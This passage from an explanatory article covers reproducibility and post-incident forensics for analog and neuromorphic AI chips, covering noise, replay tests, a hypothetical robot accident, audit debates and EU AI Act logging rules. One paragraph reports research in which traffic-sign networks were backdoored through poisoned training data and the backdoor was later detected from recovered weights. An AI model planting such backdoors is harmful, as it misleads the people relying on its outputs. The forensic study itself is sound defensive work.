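The team measured the variation by repeatedly presenting the same batches of points to the chip and recording every spike. They then trained networks in a software simulation, adding the chip's imperfections one after another. The table gives the median test error at each stage.

| Simulated imperfections | Weights only | Weights and delays |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings suited to the chip | 8.15% | 4.15% |
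| Also 6-bit weights | 9.60% | 5.05% |
| Also lasting differences between neurons | 9.70% | 5.60% |
| Also trial-to-trial variation | 12.50% | 7.90% |
| Also small errors in the delays | not applicable | 9.30% |
| Real chip | 13.95% | 7.40% |

In the weights-only networks, lasting differences between neurons added 0.1 percentage points to the error, while trial-to-trial variation added 2.8 points. A likely reason is that training could adapt to the lasting differences, as it did in the Pong experiment, but not to errors that changed with every batch.

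In this comparison, the contribution of each imperfection may depend on the order in which the team added them. In the networks with delays, the results with and without trial-to-trial variation overlapped considerably, and the full simulation predicted more errors than the real chip made. The figures are error rates, so they don't show how many points received a different answer when they were run on the chip again.

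For replay, how quickly the variation changes matters as much as its size. Göltz and colleagues point out that the slow part of 1/f noise hardly changes within a batch but differs between batches, so they model the variation as a random shift in each neuron's threshold that lasts for a whole batch. Two runs within the same batch will agree better than two runs an hour apart.

The same threshold shift can affect some spikes much more than others. Raising the threshold by 1 millivolt delays a spike by 0.1 microseconds if the neuron's voltage is rising by 10 millivolts per microsecond, and by 1 microsecond if it is rising by 1 millivolt per microsecond. If the voltage would have peaked only half a millivolt above the old threshold, the neuron doesn't fire at all. When the output depends on which neuron fires first, any of these changes can alter it.

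BrainScaleS-1 has an additional source of variation. It stores many of its neuron settings as charge on floating gates, and Petrovici, Vogginger and colleagues (2014) report in *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* that the stored voltage varies slightly each time the chip writes it. They measured several settings 30 times in each neuron on prototype hardware. The standard deviation was below 10 millivolts for the vast majority of neurons, in a total range of 1.8 volts. For synaptic weights, they assume a variation of up to 30% of the average value.

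In a digit-recognition network that Schmitt and colleagues ran on BrainScaleS-1, the resting voltage and the firing threshold were only 50 millivolts apart on the chip, so an error of 10 millivolts in either would change the gap by a fifth. Schmitt and colleagues attribute most of the variability left after calibration to errors that change with each write, which calibration can't remove.

Petrovici and colleagues also recorded 400 responses of a neuron in quick succession without rewriting its settings. These varied much less than responses measured after separate writes. On such a chip, reloading the saved settings before a replay therefore makes the replay less faithful than leaving them alone. If someone has reconfigured the chip since the original run, the analog values from that run are gone, even though the file with the intended settings is intact.

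### When networks amplify small differences

In a recurrent network, neurons feed signals back to one another, so a small difference between two runs can grow or shrink as it circulates. Suppose each step multiplies the difference by a factor g. With g = 1.1, a difference of 0.1% of the signal range grows to the full range in about 73 steps. If a step takes 10 microseconds, the membrane time constant assumed earlier for BrainScaleS-2, this happens in less than a millisecond. With g = 0.9, every difference fades. Fresh noise with standard deviation s at each step then builds up only to

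s/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3s

The same circuit can respond consistently or variably to a repeated input, depending on what the input is. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers stimulated one neuron 25 times in the same way. When the input current was constant, the spike times varied from trial to trial. When the current fluctuated randomly but followed the same pattern in every trial, the spike times were highly repeatable. Researchers have since repeated the variability experiment in silico.

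Under a constant current, a neuron starts charging again after each spike, so a late spike also delays the next. If each interval has an independent error of 1%, the hundredth spike is off by about √100 × 1%, or 10% of an interval. A fluctuating current repeatedly pushes the voltage across the threshold at particular moments, which corrects earlier timing errors. A recorded run with rapidly changing inputs may therefore be easier to repeat than one with nearly constant inputs.

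Some recurrent networks are built to remove small differences in their input. Petrovici and colleagues studied an attractor network, which stores patterns of activity and tends to settle into one of them. In simulations with 25 modules, stimulating any given pattern in six of them was enough to activate the whole pattern in every valid attempt. Small input differences would therefore disappear once the network had settled. But at times two or more patterns were about equally active, and a small difference could then decide which one became dominant.

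*Determinism in the Undetermined (2026)* proves that random spike timing has no effect on the final result in networks that have no feedback loops and whose neurons conserve charge. Suppose a neuron fires whenever it has collected 10 units of charge, and each spike uses up exactly 10. If it receives 37 units in total, all of them positive, it will eventually fire three times and keep 7 units, no matter when the charge arrives. The proof doesn't apply to the BrainScaleS neurons, because their charge leaks away, so inputs arriving far apart have less effect than inputs arriving together. It also covers only variation in timing. If noise in a synapse changed the total from 39 to 41 units, the neuron would fire four times instead of three.

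How a network represents its answer also affects how repeatable its results are. Schmitt and colleagues' digit network counts spikes over a period and takes the output neuron that fires most as its answer, a method they describe as inherently robust against timing errors. The yin-yang network depends on single spikes and lacks this protection.

### Repeated runs in place of exact replay

When exact replay is impossible, an engineer can run the recorded inputs many times and test whether the recorded behaviour fits the distribution of the results. Suppose 1,000 runs give an average pedestrian score of 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the recording shows 4.8. This is almost six standard deviations below the average, so ordinary noise is an unlikely explanation. The test alone doesn't identify the cause, which could be a change in the weights, an input missing from the recording, or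 a difference in the chip's temperature.

If the recording contains only the decision, there is less to compare. Suppose the chip originally missed a pedestrian but detects the pedestrian in all 1,000 repeated runs. With 95% confidence, the chance of a miss under the replay conditions is below 0.3%. Either the original miss was a rare event or the conditions were different.

A recorded decision that fits the distribution is weaker evidence. If the chip misses the pedestrian in 300 of the 1,000 runs, the original miss is compatible with an unchanged chip, but also with a chip that had different weights at the time and would have missed the pedestrian 90% of the time. The miss is three times as likely under the second explanation, though a three-to-one ratio from a single event is weak evidence.

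Recording more outputs makes the test much more sensitive. If a fault shifts all 256 outputs of a crossbar in the same direction by 0.3 standard deviations, no single output will look unusual. But if the outputs' errors are independent, their average has a sixteenth of the noise of a single output, so the shift amounts to 4.8 standard deviations of the average. The engineer should choose a comparison like this before looking at the results. Testing each of the 256 outputs separately at the usual 5% level would produce about 13 false alarms on an unchanged chip.

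The repeated runs also have to include all the variation that could have separated them from the original. Suppose fast noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a slow offset that changes between sessions has one of 2 units. A hundred runs in a single session will show a spread of about 1 unit. The original run took place in another session, so its typical difference from their average is

√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3 units

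The engineer would see a difference of three standard deviations and might conclude that the chip had changed when it had not. Spreading the runs over many sessions avoids this mistake. On a chip like BrainScaleS-1, if someone has rewritten the settings since the original run, the engineer should also rewrite them between sessions. Neither precaution corrects for how much the devices have aged since the original run, which needs a separate estimate.

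When a robot's decisions affect its later inputs, comparing runs step by step makes little sense after the first different decision. The engineer can instead compare overall outcomes, such as how often the robot leaves the line or how long it takes to reach its goal. These broad measures may miss a fault that affects only one situation, so it also helps to test individual decisions with their recorded inputs.

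From repeated runs, a designer can learn that an unchanged chip would miss a certain pedestrian about three times in ten, and so that the margin was too small, but not which fluctuation caused the original miss. If the original recording includes the converter outputs, it may show which columns were unusually high or low at that moment. If it contains only the decision, that information is lost, and further runs can't recover it because each has new noise.

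## Reconstructing a deployed system after an incident

Repeated runs show how a chip responds to recorded inputs now, but after an accident an investigator also has to find out what state the chip was in at the time. In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot that detects people with a camera and an analog phase-change chip fails to stop for a worker and injures her. The operator switches the robot off at once, and an investigator receives it the next day. The investigator wants to know whether the network as delivered would also have missed the worker, whether the chip had changed since delivery, or whether momentary noise tipped a close decision.

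The answer depends on where the weights in the robot's chip came from. If the chip is file-programmed, the manufacturer wrote its weights from a digital master copy 100 days before the accident. If it is loop-trained, engineers trained the network on this particular chip and fixed the weights, also 100 days before. If it is a learning chip, it has been adjusting its own weights in the warehouse and finished its latest learning session 20 seconds before the accident.

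### What survives in each case

The table lists what each kind of evidence can show, if someone has kept it.

| Evidence | File-programmed chip | Loop-trained chip | Learning chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip itself | Weights close to those on the day | Weights close to those on the day | Weights after the last learning session, changed by drift |
| Digital master copy | Exact intended weights | Exact intended weights, fitted to this chip | Weights at delivery only |
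| Input log | Allows repeated runs | Allows repeated runs | Allows repeated runs and repeated learning, with different random steps |
| Write log | Dates of programming and refreshes | Dates of programming and refreshes | Pulses requested, without their effects |
| Calibration data | Average drift and circuit faults | Needed to interpret the weights | Needed to interpret the weights |
| Sister chips | Show whether other copies make the same mistake | Of little use without retraining or adjustment | Have learned from other experiences |

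The file-programmed chip is the easiest to investigate. Drift slows with age, so a cell with a drift exponent of 0.05 loses only about 0.05% of its conductance between day 100 and day 101. If the investigator waits ten days, the loss is only 0.5%. Apart from slow fluctuations, reading the chip then is almost as good as reading it on the day of the accident.

The investigator can run the recorded camera images through the master copy in software, through the robot's own chip, and through sister chips of the same age. If all of them miss the worker, the fault is in the trained network, and every robot with the same file probably shares it. If only the robot's chip misses her, that chip has a defect or has aged unusually. If all of them nearly always detect her, the original miss was caused by either a rare effect of noise or a condition missing from the log, such as a hot chip. Refreshing the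 cells before the investigator arrives would destroy the evidence of a fault in this chip, but not of a fault in the file.

The same comparisons are harder to interpret for the loop-trained chip. Its weights compensate for its own faults, so another chip of the same design, or ideal software, might miss the worker with the same weights even if the original normally detects her. It therefore matters much more whether the original chip survived the accident. If the collision crushed a file-programmed chip, the investigator could still test its file on other chips, whereas a loop-trained chip's weights would have lost the circuits they were meant for, which only good calibration data could partly replace.

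For the learning chip, the master copy shows what the robot would have done on its first day. If the robot reliably detects the worker with those weights, a change since delivery probably contributed to the accident. The investigator then needs the weights as they were at the time. Switching the robot off partly preserved them by stopping the learning, and the investigator should keep learning from resuming when the power returns. But the cells kept drifting while the power was off. They had been written only 20 seconds before the accident, and drift is fastest soon after writing, so a cell with a drift exponent of 0.05 loses about a third of its conductance by the next day.

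### From an error in the weights to an error in the decision

In a favourable case, the last learning session rewrote every cell, so all cells have the same age. The investigator reads them one day and ten days after the accident, with an error of 1% each time. From these readings, the investigator can estimate each cell's conductance at the time of the accident with an error of about 6%, as in the earlier drift calculation.

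To test these weights without risking the original chip, the investigator writes them to a sister chip, after adjusting them for its circuits. No experiment supplies a typical error for this step, so take 3% as an example. If the two errors are independent, the total is

√(6² + 3²) ≈ 6.7%

The larger error dominates, and even perfect copying would reduce the total only to 6%.

For a weight at the top of its range, w_max, the error is 0.067 w_max. The formula for effective bits that Karfakis and Gupta use gives

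log₂[2/(√12 × 0.067)] ≈ 3.1 bits

so the investigator knows this weight about as well as if someone had rounded it to one of eight or nine levels. Smaller weights have smaller errors, unless they are the difference between two large conductances that nearly cancel.

Three bits per weight can still be enough to explain a decision, because a decision combines many weights and their independent errors partly cancel. If each weight w_i multiplies an input x_i and has a relative error ε, the error in the sum is

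σ = ε √(Σ (w_i x_i)²)

Say the robot brakes when the sum of 100 such products is above zero, and each product is either +0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.067, the error in the sum is 0.067 × 0.1 × √100 = 0.067.

If the reconstructed weights give a sum of −0.5 for the images from the accident, that sum is more than seven times the error in magnitude, so the chip's weights at that moment almost certainly favoured driving on. If the master copy gives +0.6 for the same images, the investigator can conclude that the weights changed after delivery and that this change caused the miss.

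With a reconstructed sum of −0.05, the same evidence tells us very little about why the chip missed the worker. Before taking the miss into account, there is a 23% chance that the true sum was positive. In that case, the chip would normally have braked, and it missed the worker only because of noise. More runs on the sister chip wouldn't help, since they would all use the same uncertain weights.

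This example makes three generous assumptions. It has only one layer, whereas errors in the earlier layers of a real network would also change the inputs x_i. It treats the errors as independent, but a mistake about the chip's temperature shifts many estimates in the same direction. It also uses a threshold of zero. A shared error that scaled every weight equally would leave the sign of the sum unchanged, but it could reverse a comparison with a fixed nonzero threshold.

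The readings are also more precise than ordinary phase-change cells allow. With a 4% error per reading, back-dating gives a 24% error, and copying adds little. A full-scale weight then has only about 1.3 effective bits, and a sum of −0.5 is only about twice its error. A poor reconstruction can therefore still be good enough if the margin is wide, but the margin has to be wider the sooner the accident followed the last write.

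### What investigators can do with digital systems

Recovering a network is much easier when its weights are digital, even if the network has kept learning after deployment. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called AiP that extracts a neural network from a memory image, a copy of everything in a computer's memory at one time.

AiP first searches the main memory for the software object that represents the network, then follows pointers (stored addresses) from it to each layer. The weights are often in the graphics card's memory, stored as long rows of unlabeled numbers. AiP uses the names, shapes and addresses from the main memory to match these numbers to layers, and discards leftovers from earlier calculations. It then loads the weights into an empty copy of the network on the investigator's computer.

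The team tested AiP on 30 networks of five types, built in six versions of two common software frameworks. The largest had 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered every weight, taking from just over a minute to about six hours, and each network had the same accuracy after recovery as before.

In another test, which resembles the case of the learning robot, the team kept training two traffic-sign networks and took a memory image every five minutes, ten in all. Partway through, they added manipulated pictures to the training data that taught the networks a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network misread any sign that carries it. Between two successive memory images, the share of successful attacks on one network rose from near zero to about 98%, and it stayed there after the training data were clean again. The recovered networks matched the running ones in accuracy and attack success every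 time, so an investigator with only the ten memory images could have dated the attack to within five minutes. Accuracy and attack success would not reveal small mismatches in individual weights, which a memory image taken during an update might contain.

Access to the weights also helped with the diagnosis. In a related experiment with other poisoned networks, a method that used the recovered weights found the backdoor every time, while one that could only send inputs and observe outputs never found it and took roughly 25 to 40 times as long.

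Weights alone are not always enough to rerun a digital network. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose network, with 9.3 million weights in 34 layers, AiP could recover. The recovered network would not run because its designers had written some of its layers themselves. The team's new tool, ZEN, also recovers the program code. It identified the drone's network as a modified version of a public one, YOLOv5, and found nine added classes, eight added functions and three changed ones. The network ran after the team applied these changes to the public version. They tested ZEN on 21 models, including the language model Llama 3.

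Like the drone's custom code, an analog chip's circuits determine what the weights do. ZEN can copy code exactly, but an investigator can only measure the circuits. Both tools also need a complete memory image and a familiar type of system, and ZEN is designed for known graphics hardware and common software frameworks. Neither tool can read conductances.

They could still help with the robot's digital parts. A memory image of its computer might contain correction factors, calibration settings and any buffered updates not yet applied as pulses. AiP can also recover the latest input to a network, which here could be the last camera image before the accident. The operator stopped the learning and kept the conductances by switching the robot off, but probably erased this digital evidence, because ordinary computer memory loses its contents without power. A better procedure would be to stop the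 learning, copy the digital memory, and then cut the power.

Researchers have carried out some of the individual steps on analog chips. Le Gallo and colleagues fitted effective weights to the arrays of HERMES, and Filippeschi and colleagues used such weights to predict a chip's outputs. Both teams controlled the chips they worked with and measured the chips' present state. Neither tried to recover a network that was still learning, run it elsewhere and compare its behaviour with the original's, as AiP did with the traffic-sign networks.

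### Do neuromorphic systems resist auditing?

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems "resist all three modes of auditing" because millions of weights keep changing with the environment, and tiny differences between weights can alter the behaviour of a whole network. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends inputs and observes outputs. In a white-box audit, the auditor inspects weights and internal signals. The third mode examines documents about the training data and the development process.

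The three versions of the robot give different results.

| Audit | File-programmed chip | Loop-trained chip | Learning chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Works on this chip and its sisters | Works on this chip | Works, but the result expires when the weights change |
| White-box | Exact file, and a chip to measure | Exact file, with calibration data to interpret it | Present weights measurable during a pause, past weights only if saved |
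| Documentation | Can describe the finished network | Can do so if it includes this chip's measurements | Goes out of date unless the robot records what it learns from |

The argument applies to much of the last column but little of the first. The first column is the more common case for now, because analog chips on sale run networks trained beforehand. The paper's most detailed example also belongs there: NorthPole, an IBM chip that ran a language model with 3 billion parameters, derived from an existing model and rounded to 4-bit weights. NorthPole's energy figures support Kashif and colleagues' point that counting arithmetic operations is a poor way to judge such hardware, but an auditor could inspect those 4-bit weights like any other file.

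Kashif and colleagues call the updates in chips that learn in use inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce, but these tasks differ in difficulty. Recording is easy for digital weights and slower for memristors. Freezing the learning only requires the chip to stop sending write pulses. On memristors, reproducing the updates is the hardest of the three because the switching is partly random.

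Learning in use also causes trouble on ordinary computers. Oygenblik and colleagues built AiP because digital products, such as phones with face recognition, also adapt after sale. The documents supplied with such a phone go out of date just as the robot's do. With the analog chip, however, even a complete record of its inputs doesn't determine its weights. Rules for "neuromorphic systems" as a class would therefore burden many chips that are easy to audit and miss digital products that change just as much. Kashif and colleagues move towards a better division when they propose classifying hardware by whether its weights are static, learn continuously or change through analog states.

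### What the EU AI Act requires

Kashif and colleagues discuss the European Union's AI Act more than any other law. They write that it requires models to be inspectable, documentable and replicable, but its articles on records require less than that.

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or undergo a "substantial modification", to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring the system's operation. For certain biometric systems, the article also lists specific contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input data that led to a match. It doesn't mention weights or any other learned state.

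A log of the robot's braking decisions, faults and learning sessions could plausibly satisfy this wording without preserving a single weight. The mention of substantial modifications might require more. The Act defines these as changes that the original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. If the manufacturer had planned for the robot to learn within stated limits, ordinary learning would probably not count. But to show when the robot exceeded those limits, the log would need some measure of how far the weights or the behaviour had moved. The Act's definition of an AI system also includes systems that adapt after deployment, so the Act was not written only for fixed models.

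Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, as it might for a robot that films workers. Six months of logs would cover the whole life of the file-programmed chip in the example, but only the last quarter of a two-year learning history.

Article 11 of the Act requires technical documentation, although Kashif and colleagues cite Article 13 for this duty. The documentation must show that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems and give authorities the information to check this. It must include at least the items listed in an annex to the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, now lets smaller companies supply these items on a simplified form.

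The same regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas (Annex III) and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through product-safety law (Annex I). A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though providers and deployers of high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The wording leaves open whether learning on the chip could count as a design change.

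These duties might not apply to the warehouse robot. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, and the Act leaves most requirements for Section B products to product-specific laws. Article 12 would probably not apply to the robot directly, so its logs would depend on machinery rules and on what the manufacturer chose to save.

### Designing chips for later investigation

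The learning chip's designers could have saved most of the information about it that the investigator lacks. The resources needed to save it depend on the size of the chip. HERMES does not learn in use, but its size, 4.2 million weights and nearly 17 million devices, is convenient for an estimate.

The cheapest measure is for the manufacturer to store a master copy of the weights away from the robot. The weights take about 4 megabytes at 8 bits each. The copy should also include the converter corrections, any transformation of the weights and the date of programming, because the weights are hard to interpret without them. If the chip keeps learning after deployment, the copy records only its starting weights.

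An input log takes far more space. A camera that delivers ten uncompressed 640-by-640-pixel colour images per second produces 44 gigabytes an hour. The robot could keep the last ten minutes in about 7 gigabytes and save them permanently after a collision. This recording would be enough to rerun the accident, but not to repeat months of learning.

A time-stamped write log needs about 8 bytes per pulse to record the device's address, the time and the direction. The log would take up about 0.9 gigabytes at the 6.4 pulses per device that the layer-by-layer method of Dupuis and colleagues needed for one task, and 51 gigabytes at the 378 pulses per device that backpropagation needed. A log of only each device's last write time would take up the 67 megabytes calculated earlier and would still help to correct for drift.

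Scheduled checkpoints are saved copies of the measured weights, so unlike a write log, they include the random effects of the pulses. One copy an hour at 8 bits per weight adds up to about 100 megabytes a day, or 37 gigabytes a year. Reading every device 100 times takes less than 7 seconds, so hourly copies would take up about 0.2% of the robot's time, and it could make them while standing still or charging. Hourly copies would narrow the search for the start of a fault to one hour, much as the memory images did for the traffic-sign networks. A final copy right after a collision would be the most valuable, because investigators could use a reading taken within seconds instead of doing a long calculation back from a reading taken the next day.

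Reference cells are devices that hold known values and aren't used by the network. Adding one column of them to an array of 256 columns increases the number of devices by 0.4%. An investigator can read these cells to estimate the average drift and detect a change in temperature. Like a single scale factor, they can't correct differences between individual cells, and they would help less with ReRAM.

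Kashif and colleagues propose a simpler record for learning chips, the weight-change ratio:

WTR = ΔW_flags / W_total

The ratio ΔW_flags/W_total is the fraction of a chip's weights that the learning rule changed in a given period. Many neuromorphic chips can reportedly signal each update with a one-bit flag, and storing one ratio per period takes very little memory. A sudden rise could reveal unexpected learning or tampering, and the chip could then restrict itself. But on a chip with 4.2 million weights, a ratio of 1% could mean that 42,000 weights moved slightly or across their whole range, and weights could still drift while the ratio is zero. The ratio is therefore much more useful for triggering an extra checkpoint than for reconstruction.

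They also suggest keeping audit logs in secure enclaves, protected areas of memory that other software can't read or alter. This would make it harder to falsify a log after an accident. Oygenblik and colleagues list secure enclaves among the obstacles to recovering a network, because they can prevent investigators from copying the memory. A manufacturer who uses them would need to arrange access for investigators in advance.

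Designers can also limit what the chip learns. If only the last layer may change, and it holds 1% of the weights, each checkpoint shrinks to 42 kilobytes, and the robot could save one after every session. The robot would be less adaptable, though how much less depends on the task. Alternatively, the robot could learn in digital memory during the day and write the new weights to the analog chip at night with program-and-verify. This would produce a new master copy every night, and the investigator would have a chip that had been programmed from a file less than a day before the incident.

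This requires digital memory for all the weights and more energy for writing. Renaudineau and colleagues give a figure of 387 picojoules per verified update for ReRAM, so rewriting 17 million devices takes about 6.5 millijoules, which is negligible for a warehouse robot. The energy would matter more for a tiny sensor that has to learn continuously on a small battery, and such sensors are among the devices for which learning directly in memristors is most attractive.
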